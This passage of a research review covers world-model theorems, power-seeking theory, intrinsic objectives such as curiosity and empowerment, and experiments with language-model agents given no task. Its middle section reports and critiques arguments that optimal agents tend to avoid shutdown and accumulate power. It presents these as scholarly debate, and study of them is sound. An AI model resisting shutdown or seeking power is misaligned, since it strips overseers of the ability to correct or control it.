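*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. For random agents, the result requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose its bets by tossing a coin would win at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

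Cifuentes also showed that much simpler bets are enough. The observer can ask the robot to bet either that the door will work r times in a row or that it will stick on the first try. At 95% reliability, the door works 58 times in a row with probability 5.1% and 59 times with probability 4.8%, while it sticks on the first try with probability 5%. A perfect robot will therefore bet on the door working when r is 58 and on it sticking when r is 59, so the observer can infer that the door's reliability is between 94.9% and 95.1%.

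The extension to partial observation is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals have no time limit. Suppose all three rooms look identical to the robot. If it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually try the clockwise door out of the office 100 times, without knowing when it does so. This strategy is as good as any other, so the robot only has to choose the right bet at the start. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty. It would also fail if the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, since a completely blind agent could then do as well as possible without knowing anything about its surroundings.

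In both versions, the agent also knows its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that has to infer its task and its environment from its own experience, so any world model has to be in its memory.

These results are good evidence that an agent cannot handle many long goals without learning a lot about its environment, and most of this knowledge will be useful for other goals too. They are weaker evidence about agents that can investigate before committing themselves. A coding agent, for instance, can run a test to find out what a change does, so it needs to know less in advance.

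### Choosing a door before the goal is known

An agent can prepare in other ways besides learning about its environment. Suppose the robot knows that it will soon receive a goal, and it has to go through one of two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a choice of three. The goal will give each of the four outcomes a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and each outcome's value independent of the others.

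Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the right door with probability 3/4. The outcome behind the left door is worth 1/2 on average. Behind the right door, the robot can wait for the goal and then take whichever of the three outcomes has the highest value. The probability that all three values are below x is x³, so the highest value has probability density 3x², and its average is

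∫₀¹ x · 3x² dx = 3/4.

More generally, the best of k such outcomes is worth k/(k + 1) on average. The robot should therefore go right, although it does not know which outcome it will want. Simon's advice to leave successors many alternatives relies on the same reasoning.

The advantage of the right door depends on several features of the example:

- **The goal arrives in time.** If the robot had to choose among the three outcomes before learning its goal, it would be choosing blindly, and the right door would also be worth only 1/2.
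- **The outcomes differ.** If the three outcomes were really the same room under three names, they would always have the same value, and the right door would again be worth 1/2.
- **No outcome is special.** Suppose the value of the left outcome could be anything from 0 to 2. It would then be worth 1 on average and would be the best of the four with probability 5/8, so the robot should go left.

Each extra option also adds less value than the one before. A fourth outcome behind the right door would raise its average value from 0.75 to 0.80, so it would not be worth having if keeping it available reduced that value by more than 0.05.

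### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

The same example can describe a robot that already knows its goal and an onlooker who doesn't. The robot goes right whenever the best outcome is on the right. An onlooker who treats the goal as a random draw should expect the robot to go right three times out of four.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this observation into a general theory. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

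Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the total reward the best policy would earn from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E averages over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. With values drawn as in the two-door example, power is 1/2 for a state the agent can never leave and 2/3 for a state from which it can settle in either of two states.

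Their main results do not require uniform values. If any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, are assigned to the four outcomes in all 24 possible ways, the highest value is behind the right door in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the futures that follow the first action include a matching copy of the futures that follow the second, then across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second.

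An agent that has been shut down has only one future, in which it stays off. Turner and colleagues therefore concluded that optimal agents that care about long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who dies immediately can reach only one final state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency is stronger the more options the agent gives up by shutting down. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make immediate death optimal for Pac-Man.

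Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove this. They acknowledge that their results cover only perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that designers do not choose reward functions at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem about shutdown depends too much on how states are counted. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents harmless simply by telling them about it.

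A defender of the theorem could reply that the number of Dreamland states would not matter, because a sensible agent would see little difference between them. But then the number of states is also a poor guide to what agents will do outside Dreamland. This is the same problem as with the three outcomes that were really one room. Counting an agent's different options requires knowing which differences it cares about, and that depends on its goal.

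A robot cannot carry cups when it is off, which is a simpler reason to expect many goals to favour staying switched on. This reason does not rely on counting states, but it applies only while the robot still has something to do. A robot whose only goal is to deliver one cup loses nothing by shutting down afterwards.

Thorstad also objects that we can learn little about an agent's actual goals by shuffling them. If an agent values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, it will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. He compares this with a person who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options means that more rearrangements favour a crime, but it does not make this person any more likely to commit one. The likely choice, for a person or an agent, depends on how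 they came to have their values.

For a trained system, the answer depends on its training. Thorstad expects advanced systems to pick up reasonable values because language models already show a good understanding of morality. Earlier researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad thinks a language model is unlikely to make this mistake, since it can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be wrong.

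This argument is weaker than it looks, because being able to explain a mistake does not always prevent it. In the grid experiments described earlier, a language model sometimes picked up a useless key, apparently because of associations from its training. This minor error is nothing like a bid for power, but it suggests that training can give a language model habits that do not serve its goal. Training could make a system more or less inclined to keep its options open than a random goal would, and we cannot predict which from the theorems.

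Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent may not pursue it, let alone at any cost. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Keeping options open can also be a reason to leave people alone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent might lose options by disempowering humanity, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

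In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the claim. He also models ignorance of an agent's goal as a random draw that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no set of preferences. From this he concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often does not help predict what an agent will do, because there may be no way to tell which of its options offers more power.

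Suppose one door always offers a choice of two outcomes. Another offers a choice of three with probability 60%, and otherwise leads to a single random outcome. If values are uniformly distributed, as before, the first door is worth more on average (0.67 versus 0.65). But if each outcome has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, the second door is worth more on average (about 0.022 versus 0.020). Someone who does not know how the values are distributed therefore cannot tell which door gives the agent more power.

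This problem disappears if one door lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes, because that door is at least as good as every other, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument about power is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

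## Can an agent draw its goals from an objective of its own?

An agent with no task can still rank the results of its actions if its designer gives it an intrinsic objective, such as a score for novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent's total reward is its task reward plus the intrinsic reward multiplied by a weight, w, that the designer sets. Adding the intrinsic reward helps when the task rarely gives a reward, as in a maze where only the exit earns one. If there is no task, the agent ranks results by the intrinsic reward alone.

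### Curiosity about what can be learned

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write this reward as

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖,

the distance between the next state the agent predicted, ŝ′, and the one that occurred, s′. An agent with this reward goes wherever its world model is least accurate. In the three rooms, the robot would try a door it had never used, and would have no more reason to use it once it could predict where the door led.

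Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors fails when something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. The standard example is a television showing static. The agent can never predict the next frame, so its error stays high and it keeps watching. The same thing can happen if the agent holds the remote control and discovers that a button turns on the static. The agent earns reward both for uncertainty that comes from lack of experience, which more observations reduce, and for uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world, which no amount of observation removes.

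Schmidhuber's second proposal, also from 1991, was to reward learning progress, the fall in the error when the model learns from an observation:

r = error before learning − error after learning.

Predicting coin flips shows how the two rewards differ. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the error is 0.5 on every flip. An agent rewarded for prediction error can earn 0.5 per flip forever, while one rewarded for progress should earn nothing. But this formula measures the error before and after the model updates on the same flip. Suppose the coin lands heads and the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1. Its error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the agent earns 0.05, although it is no better at predicting the next flip. This false progress fades only if the model adjusts less and less to each new flip.

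Bhaskara and Wang subtract from the agent's prediction error the error that would remain after unlimited practice, which a second network, the critic, learns to estimate. For the coin, both errors are 0.5, so the reward is zero. For a door that always leads to the kitchen, the remaining error is zero, so the agent is rewarded for its full prediction error until it has learned where the door goes. The critic can learn quickly because it only has to estimate how hard something is to predict, not what will happen. In a small grid world with both learnable and random events, this agent's world model improved faster and became more accurate than those of agents rewarded for prediction error or for visiting unfamiliar places.

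Hou and colleagues base the agent's reward on the difference between its model's current error on a new observation and the average error the model's previous version would have made. On a coin flip, both errors average 0.5, so the reward averages zero. Their agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with other intrinsic rewards.

These repairs deal with noise, but this kind of curiosity still runs out. Once the three-room robot knows how every door works, it has nothing left to learn, and its 256 four-step sequences tie again. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists four features of curiosity in the computational sense: a predictive model, continual learning from what the agent is doing, a reward for improving the model, and actions that depend on this reward. An agent whose model has stopped changing is therefore not curious, however varied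 its behaviour. Like reward-free exploration, curiosity can help an agent learn about its environment, but it does not determine what the agent should do with that knowledge.

### Control over what happens next

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because owning one lets them do more. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, had proposed a general measure of this advantage. An agent's empowerment is the extent to which its choice of action can determine what it observes afterwards:

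Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is the agent's action from state s, S′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, because empowerment concerns what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or step to a free neighbouring cell:

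| Position | Cells within one move | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment will leave the dead end for the open floor. The calculation can also cover several moves. On the open floor, five moves allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but these lead to only 61 different cells, so the agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits.

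Randomness lowers empowerment. If a moving floor carries the agent at random to one of five cells, its empowerment is zero because its actions don't affect where it ends up. For the same reason, an agent that seeks empowerment isn't drawn to static on a television. In the dead end, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits if each of the two actions produces the other's result one time in ten.

Maximising empowerment has led simulated agents to balance poles and move to the centre of mazes. It also gives them a reason to stay alive, since a dead agent cannot influence anything and so has zero empowerment.

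An agent that maximises empowerment may have no reason to reach a particular goal, as the three-room robot shows. In the office, with the cup in the kitchen, the robot can reach three states with its next action, assuming that the doors always work. In the kitchen it can reach four, because it can also pick up the cup. It will therefore go to the kitchen, where its empowerment is 2 bits instead of 1.58. But its empowerment is also 2 bits when it holds the cup in any room, so it has no reason to take the cup to the store room. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a desired state that offers it little control. It may not explore either, since its empowerment can be high where it is even if it knows little about anywhere else. They therefore see empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

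*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between having control, called potential empowerment, and using it, called effective empowerment. Suppose the agent is a hiker on a mountain with several trails down from the summit. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, because it could take any of the trails. An agent that maximises effective empowerment learns skills that take it down different trails. Many current methods for teaching agents skills without a task maximise something like effective empowerment.

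Salge and colleagues had also conjectured that empowerment would help an agent pursue a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues proved a limited version of this. If there are finitely many states and no direction of reward is more likely than another, a state's empowerment guarantees the agent a minimum ability to adapt to a reward it learns about later.

The guarantee can fail when some goals are more likely than others. A dial with 1,000 settings gives a robot almost 10 bits of empowerment, but the dial is useless if nobody's goal depends on it. Ji and colleagues also proved that, when states vary continuously, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still give the agent almost no ability to adapt. The theorems about power also counted options and had the same problem.

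### Variety for its own sake

An agent on a summit with ten trails below it has high potential empowerment even if it never takes one. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose rewarding the agent for the variety of what it actually does. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is

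V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ · ( α·H(A | sₜ) + β·H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

H is entropy, a measure of variety. It is zero when only one thing can happen and ln 5 = 1.61 when five things are equally likely. The first H measures the variety of the agent's actions and the second the variety of their results, with weights α and β. The sum runs over all future steps t, with later steps discounted by γ.

When only the variety of actions counts (α = 1, β = 0), the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the discounted value of the state it leads to. If all available futures are equally good, the agent moves at random. If only one action leads to a good future, the agent nearly always takes it.

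This explains how such an agent can look for food without a reward for eating. Suppose it has five actions and γ is 0.99. If it could choose freely among all five forever, its total would be 1.61/(1 − 0.99) = 161. Walking straight to food five steps away loses at most about 8 of this. An agent that starves has only one action left, staying where it is, so it gets nothing from then on. An agent with low energy therefore does much better by walking to the food.

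Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulated building with food in each of its four rooms. The agent wandered through all the rooms when it had plenty of energy and went directly to food when it did not. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random soon starved.

In another simulation, a "mouse" had to reach food near a "cat" that chased it. The mouse often led the cat around an obstacle and then went to the food, circling about equally often in each direction. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive used a similar strategy, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The same principle made a simulated four-legged robot walk, jump and spin without being instructed to.

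Rewarding variety of results brings back the problem of noise. When β was above zero, a room that moved the agent about at random could attract it. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they could not reliably reach food from inside. Setting β to zero removes the attraction, but the objective then counts the actions the agent chooses among whether or not they have any effect. Five buttons that do nothing are worth as much as five that open different doors, whereas an empowerment calculation would treat the five useless buttons as one option.

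### Expectations that work as a goal

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain action as well as perception, describes an agent with a probability model of its observations. The model gives a high probability to the observations the agent "prefers", such as a normal body temperature. The agent then favours plans with a low expected free energy. For each future step, Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives a formula that amounts to

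G = E[ −ln P(o) ] − expected information gain,

where P(o) is the probability that the model assigns in advance to observation o. The information gain is how much the observation will change the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. This part of the formula makes the agent curious.

The preferences are in P(o). Suppose a robot's model gives a charged battery a probability of 0.9 and a flat one 0.1. Seeing a charged battery adds −ln 0.9 = 0.11 to G, and seeing a flat one adds −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Since the robot picks plans that keep G low, this works like a reward that is 2.2 higher for a charged battery than for a flat one. If the two probabilities were swapped, the robot would pick plans that run its battery down. If both were 0.5, the battery's charge would make no difference to this part of G, and the robot would choose between plans only by what it would learn from them.

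The 0.9 therefore serves as a goal, although it looks like a forecast. It need not be accurate, since a robot's model can include a preference for a charged battery even if the battery is usually flat. Kiefer agrees that in practice these preferences work much like a reward function. He still calls them intrinsic because they are part of the agent's make-up, and he notes that some versions of the theory use one model for both predictions and preferences. An animal's preferences would correspond to the conditions it needs to stay alive, whereas researchers chose the preferences of the simulated agents described below.

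### A comparison with two food sources

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) compares a maximum occupancy agent with an active inference agent in a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal provides 15, and the agent dies when it has none left. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent has to visit a corner to find out whether it has any. The active inference agent has no preference among states except that it assigns a low probability to having no energy. The maximum occupancy agent has no preferences, and its score counts only the variety of its actions.

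The active inference agent's behavior depended on a setting that controlled how consistently it chose the plan it rated best. The table compares the maximum occupancy agent with two active inference agents, one that lived about as long and one with the most consistent setting.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, similar lifespan | Active inference, most consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 | Almost none |
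| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% | 99.8% |

The most consistent active inference agent lived for an average of 4,883 steps, compared with 539 for the least consistent. It did this by settling on one food source and rarely leaving. The maximum occupancy agent ranged widely when its energy was above about 15 and headed for food when it was lower.

Goal-directed action therefore appeared without anyone coding food as a goal, but it depended on how the programmers defined death. In their simulation, an agent with no energy has only one action available forever, which gives death a score of zero. If they had let a dead agent keep choosing among five actions that did nothing, dying would not have lowered its score, and it would have had no reason to eat.

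Kiefer raises the related objection that death has low entropy only in a toy world. A real body decays into a much more disordered state, so an agent seeking variety in the world as a whole ought to favor death. He concludes that the principle relies on a hidden constraint, because it assumes an agent separate from its environment, with its own actions. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote accept that the pressure to survive comes from how the model treats final states.

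The active inference agent's behaviour also depended on the penalty for dying. Its stated preferences gave death a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of −ln(10⁻⁶)/(1 − 0.99), or about 1,382. With that penalty, the agent survived far longer but explored little. With no penalty, all but the more consistent agents rated being nearly dead above being well fed. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a penalty of 100, which produced both survival and exploration but corresponds to giving death a probability of 0.37. The comparison is good evidence that the two objectives can produce different behaviour, but someone still had to choose the penalty for dying.

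They also tested an empowerment agent, which stayed near one food source. This was a weak test of empowerment, because the agent looked only five moves ahead and the other source was eight moves away. Looking ten moves ahead would have meant checking 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, sequences from every state.

### Agents that choose their own goals

None of these objectives gives the agent a particular target, such as growing a plant, that it can either reach or fail to reach. An autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") agent sets such targets for itself. It invents or selects a goal, attempts it, checks whether it succeeded, learns from the attempt and chooses another. It needs a rule for choosing, and a common one is to practise whatever it is getting better at.

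*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this with a language model. The model plays Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up and combining objects. Plants need water, herbivores need plants, and carnivores need herbivores. Each goal pairs an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a starting set of objects. Most of the about 20 million combinations are impossible because a needed object is missing. The main experiment used 25,000 of them, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

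The system estimates how likely the agent is to achieve each goal, C(g), and compares this with its estimate from some time earlier:

progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |.

It then picks goals with a probability proportional to their progress. Suppose there were only four:

| Goal | Chance of success earlier | Chance now | Progress | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up water | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 2% |
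| Grow a plant | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 24% |
| Grow a herbivore | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 73% |
| Grow a lion without water | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The agent mostly practises growing herbivores, since it has nearly mastered picking up water and cannot grow a lion. It also returns to growing plants because the formula ignores the sign of the change, so forgetting counts as much as learning. MAGELLAN chooses all goals at random at first, and a fifth of them later on, to discover new ones worth practising.

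MAGELLAN trains a second version of the language model to predict success from recent attempts, because repeatedly testing the agent on all 25,000 goals would take too long. The model represents similar goals in similar ways, so practising one also updates the estimates for the others.

After 500,000 attempts, the agent using MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in all four categories of possible goal: picking things up, and growing plants, herbivores and carnivores. Neither choosing goals at random nor tracking progress on each goal separately achieved this. A method that tracked progress by category learned faster, but experts had to tell it which goals belonged together and which were impossible. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of its chance of success were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the method that tracked each goal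 separately.

MAGELLAN shows that an agent can organise its own practice well, but the agent does not invent its goals. The researchers supplied every instruction, every starting scene and the test of success, and the agent learned from an ordinary reward for passing that test. Its language model was also tiny by current standards, with 248 million parameters.

Language models can write new goals themselves. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes recent systems that have a model write training problems and then select or improve them using a definition of interestingness, a reward or a program that checks answers. Simon's search for whatever is interesting needed a similar rule.

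Models also choose differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models differed in their patterns of choice when they could set their own goals, and that none matched the full range of human exploration.

### Adults, children and agents in the same game

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) set out to find which intrinsic objectives resemble human exploration. They had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Crafter is a simple game like Minecraft, in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. The players learned the controls but had no assigned aim and saw no score. The researchers measured progress by counting achievements such as making a pickaxe.

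They also trained artificial agents on a million steps of the game each. One kind earned a reward for finding unfamiliar situations, another for visiting varied ones, and a third for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. Adults explored better on every measure than the first two kinds, which were intrinsically motivated. The agents rewarded for achievements also beat those two kinds on most measures, and matched the adults on the average number of achievements per game. Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores.

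Some of the human advantage probably came from experience. Most players had played video games before, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. Without being told, they could guess that wood would be useful for making tools.

The researchers then calculated three measures from the recorded games:

| Measure | What it captured | Link with people's achievements | Change over time |
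|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Variety of situations the player had been in | Positive | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Empowerment | How far the player's actions had led to distinct, predictable results | Positive | Rose steadily |
| Information gain | How new the player's actions were in each situation | No consistent link | Fell for people as new things ran out |

Entropy and empowerment followed these patterns in both people and agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might do best by seeking variety early and control later, but they did not train an agent that way.

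The links with achievement are weaker evidence about motives than they appear. The researchers defined a situation mainly by what the player was facing and carrying. Making a pickaxe gives the player something new to carry, so it creates a new situation and tends to raise both entropy and empowerment. A player who cared only about making tools would therefore score well on both.

The result for information gain is also weak evidence against learning progress. Information gain scores an action by how often the player has tried it in the same situation, with 0.69 for the first time, 0.41 for the second and 0.10 for the tenth, so pressing a useless button scores the same as making a discovery. In other experiments that Gaven and colleagues cite, people free to choose among learning activities did take their own progress into account.

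Lidayan and colleagues also transcribed what players said to themselves. Children expressed goals, such as "I need meat!", in 21% of their remarks, compared with 10% for adults. Children who expressed goals more often tended to unlock more achievements (a correlation of 0.8), while asking questions showed no such link. This could mean that putting a goal into words helps a child explore. But the result comes from only ten children, and a child who is already doing well may simply have more goals to talk about.

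## What do language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task?

An agent that runs on a large language model can write itself a goal in plain words, such as "build a tower", without a programmed score for novelty or control. Since 2025, researchers have given such agents tools and a memory but no task, and recorded what they do. Someone still has to write software to keep the agent running, because a language model normally stops after it answers.

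### Eighteen runs with no task

Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, describes one such experiment in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. He told each agent in its prompt that it had "no external task" and could do what it wanted. In each cycle, the agent could save and read notes or message a human operator, but it could not run programs. It ended the cycle with a note to itself, which the software passed on to the next cycle.

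Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it developed theories about its own nature.

| Model | Built projects | Tested itself | Theorised about its nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
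| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each kept to one pattern in all three runs. If each run had fallen into a pattern at random, with the same overall frequencies, at least three of the six models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. Szeider used settings that make word choice less random, which probably made each model's three runs more alike. But Grok 4 had the least random setting and still produced all three patterns. The boundaries between the patterns are also blurry, since Grok's project was a simulation of emotions.

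One o3 run shows how far a project could develop, with the agent working on one idea for eight cycles and using the results of each stage in the next. The agent began with ant colonies, where ants mark good routes with a chemical called pheromone, a method that some route-finding programs imitate. In the third cycle, it started developing the idea of a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes. Over the next few cycles, it wrote out an algorithm, worked through the mathematics for a choice between two routes, planned an experiment and wrote a program to run it. In the tenth cycle, it traced through the program by hand, found four mistakes and planned to correct them.

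In one run that tested its foresight about itself, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself. For its next experiment, it predicted more vaguely that it would start with some kind of reflection.

### Thirty hours on an island

Szeider's agents could do little except write. *Is this machine playing?* describes an experiment in which Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and their colleagues at MIT also gave agents a simulated body. The researchers put 13 copies of an agent named Eko, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of the same island for 30 hours. The island had twelve small blocks, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest a column called the Spire. The agent read a text description of where everything was, and it could move,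 stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

Every hour, the software restored the island to its original state and cleared the model's conversation. Only the agent's files survived, including a log of what it had done, a file of techniques and beliefs, and any programs it had written. An agent could therefore use what it had learned in earlier hours, but not anything it had built on the island.

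The 13 agents started out identical but soon did different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four stacked at least ten blocks in a single column. Some threw blocks through the ring as if it were a basketball hoop, or rolled the rock at blocks arranged like bowling pins. Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out figures on the ground. In each of 25 consecutive hours, it checked its list of past figures and chose a new one, such as a butterfly or a sailboat. Agents also spent some time doing nothing, and replied with a single full stop when the software prompted them to continue.

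Agent 10 set itself the challenge of juggling two blocks. In hour 22, it ran a program that reported 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed this was impossible, because a thrown block took about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled its record, added a delay and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

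The researchers regard this behaviour as play, partly because the agents made up unnecessary rules and pursued goals that served no further purpose. Autotelic agents also set their own goals, but their designers build in a procedure for it, whereas Eko's prompts contained no instruction to invent goals.

### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave each of the 13 agents four tasks, with an hour per task. They compared the results with those of 13 new agents, which used the same model but had empty memory files.

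| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 62% built more than two (most: 16) | 15% built more than two (most: 6) |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

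Twelve blocks are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to discover that new blocks appeared when the rock landed hard enough. Nearly all the experienced agents had discovered this during their 30 hours. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 62% and 15% would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

One newcomer also found the trick. It built two towers and concluded that this was the maximum. Believing it had finished the task, it began exploring. It moved the rock, noticed an extra block, tested what had caused it and went on to build five towers.

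To test whether the notes caused the difference, the researchers deleted every mention of one belief from an agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times on each task. Without its notes about making blocks from the rock, agent 2 typically built two towers instead of six, while its results on the other tasks stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that the skill came from the notes, because the two versions were otherwise identical. However, the researchers tested only three agents, which they chose themselves.

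Some notes did harm. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks on top of one another was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. Deleting this false note made its towers significantly taller. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it only about two centimetres, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never stood on a raised platform during the 30 hours or the tests, although other agents routinely did.

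Six agents worked out a throwing technique that the designers did not know was possible. Agent 1 found it in hour 6, when it threw a block upwards during a jump. The block reached a height of 32, but the agent had expected about 26. A throw from the ground reached 19.6. The agent suspected that the block was picking up some of the speed of the agent's body. If so, a block thrown while the agent was falling should not go as high as one thrown from the ground. The agent tried this, and the block reached only 16.3.

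The explanation was right. In the simulator, the velocity of a thrown object is

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·b,

where s is the speed of the throw (at most 10 metres per second), d is its direction, u points straight up and b is the velocity of the agent's body. A full-strength vertical throw from the ground therefore starts at 16 metres per second. If the body is rising at 20 metres per second, the block starts at 23 and rises about twice as far, since the rise grows with the square of the speed. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, had added the last term when it wrote the code for the island, and the researchers had not asked for it. When they deleted agent 1's notes on the technique, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one.

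These tests show that the agents learned more from their free activity than they would have from no experience. No comparison group spent 30 hours exploring under instructions, so the tests do not establish that free activity is a good way to learn. Agent 12 did not learn in 30 hours that jumping works. An agent that systematically tried every action in many places, as Jin and colleagues' reward-free explorer does, would probably have learned it.

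### Which plans lasted

Some goals survived the hourly resets. Agent 1 tried to climb the Spire on and off for five hours. Its first jump fell 3.3 metres short. It then tried standing on a block it had carried up, tried stacking two blocks, and later made a ladder from the rock and a block. At the start of hour 22, Agent 10's notes listed two-block juggling as an unsolved problem. Without such notes, neither agent would have known at the start of an hour what it had been trying to do.

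The researchers had a language model look for episodes of play in 23 runs, ten of them with models from other companies. It found 682, of which 162 spanned more than one hour. Those 162 include games and rituals that an agent returned to, so the number overstates how often agents worked towards a single result over several hours. Agent 9 spent the second half of its 30 hours laying out a different pattern every hour, each a complete project rather than a step towards a larger one.

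The researchers introduced resets because, without them, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. But the resets also erased everything the agents had built, so it is hard to know whether they could have sustained a long building project.

Agents also dropped or changed goals, usually for good reasons. Agent 1 carried the ring to the top of the Spire, found that it would not fit there, tried the next platform and then left it on a lower one. After agent 9 accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it gave up its throwing experiment and built a heart from blocks as a memorial. Agent 12, however, gave up climbing because of a false belief that it did not test again.

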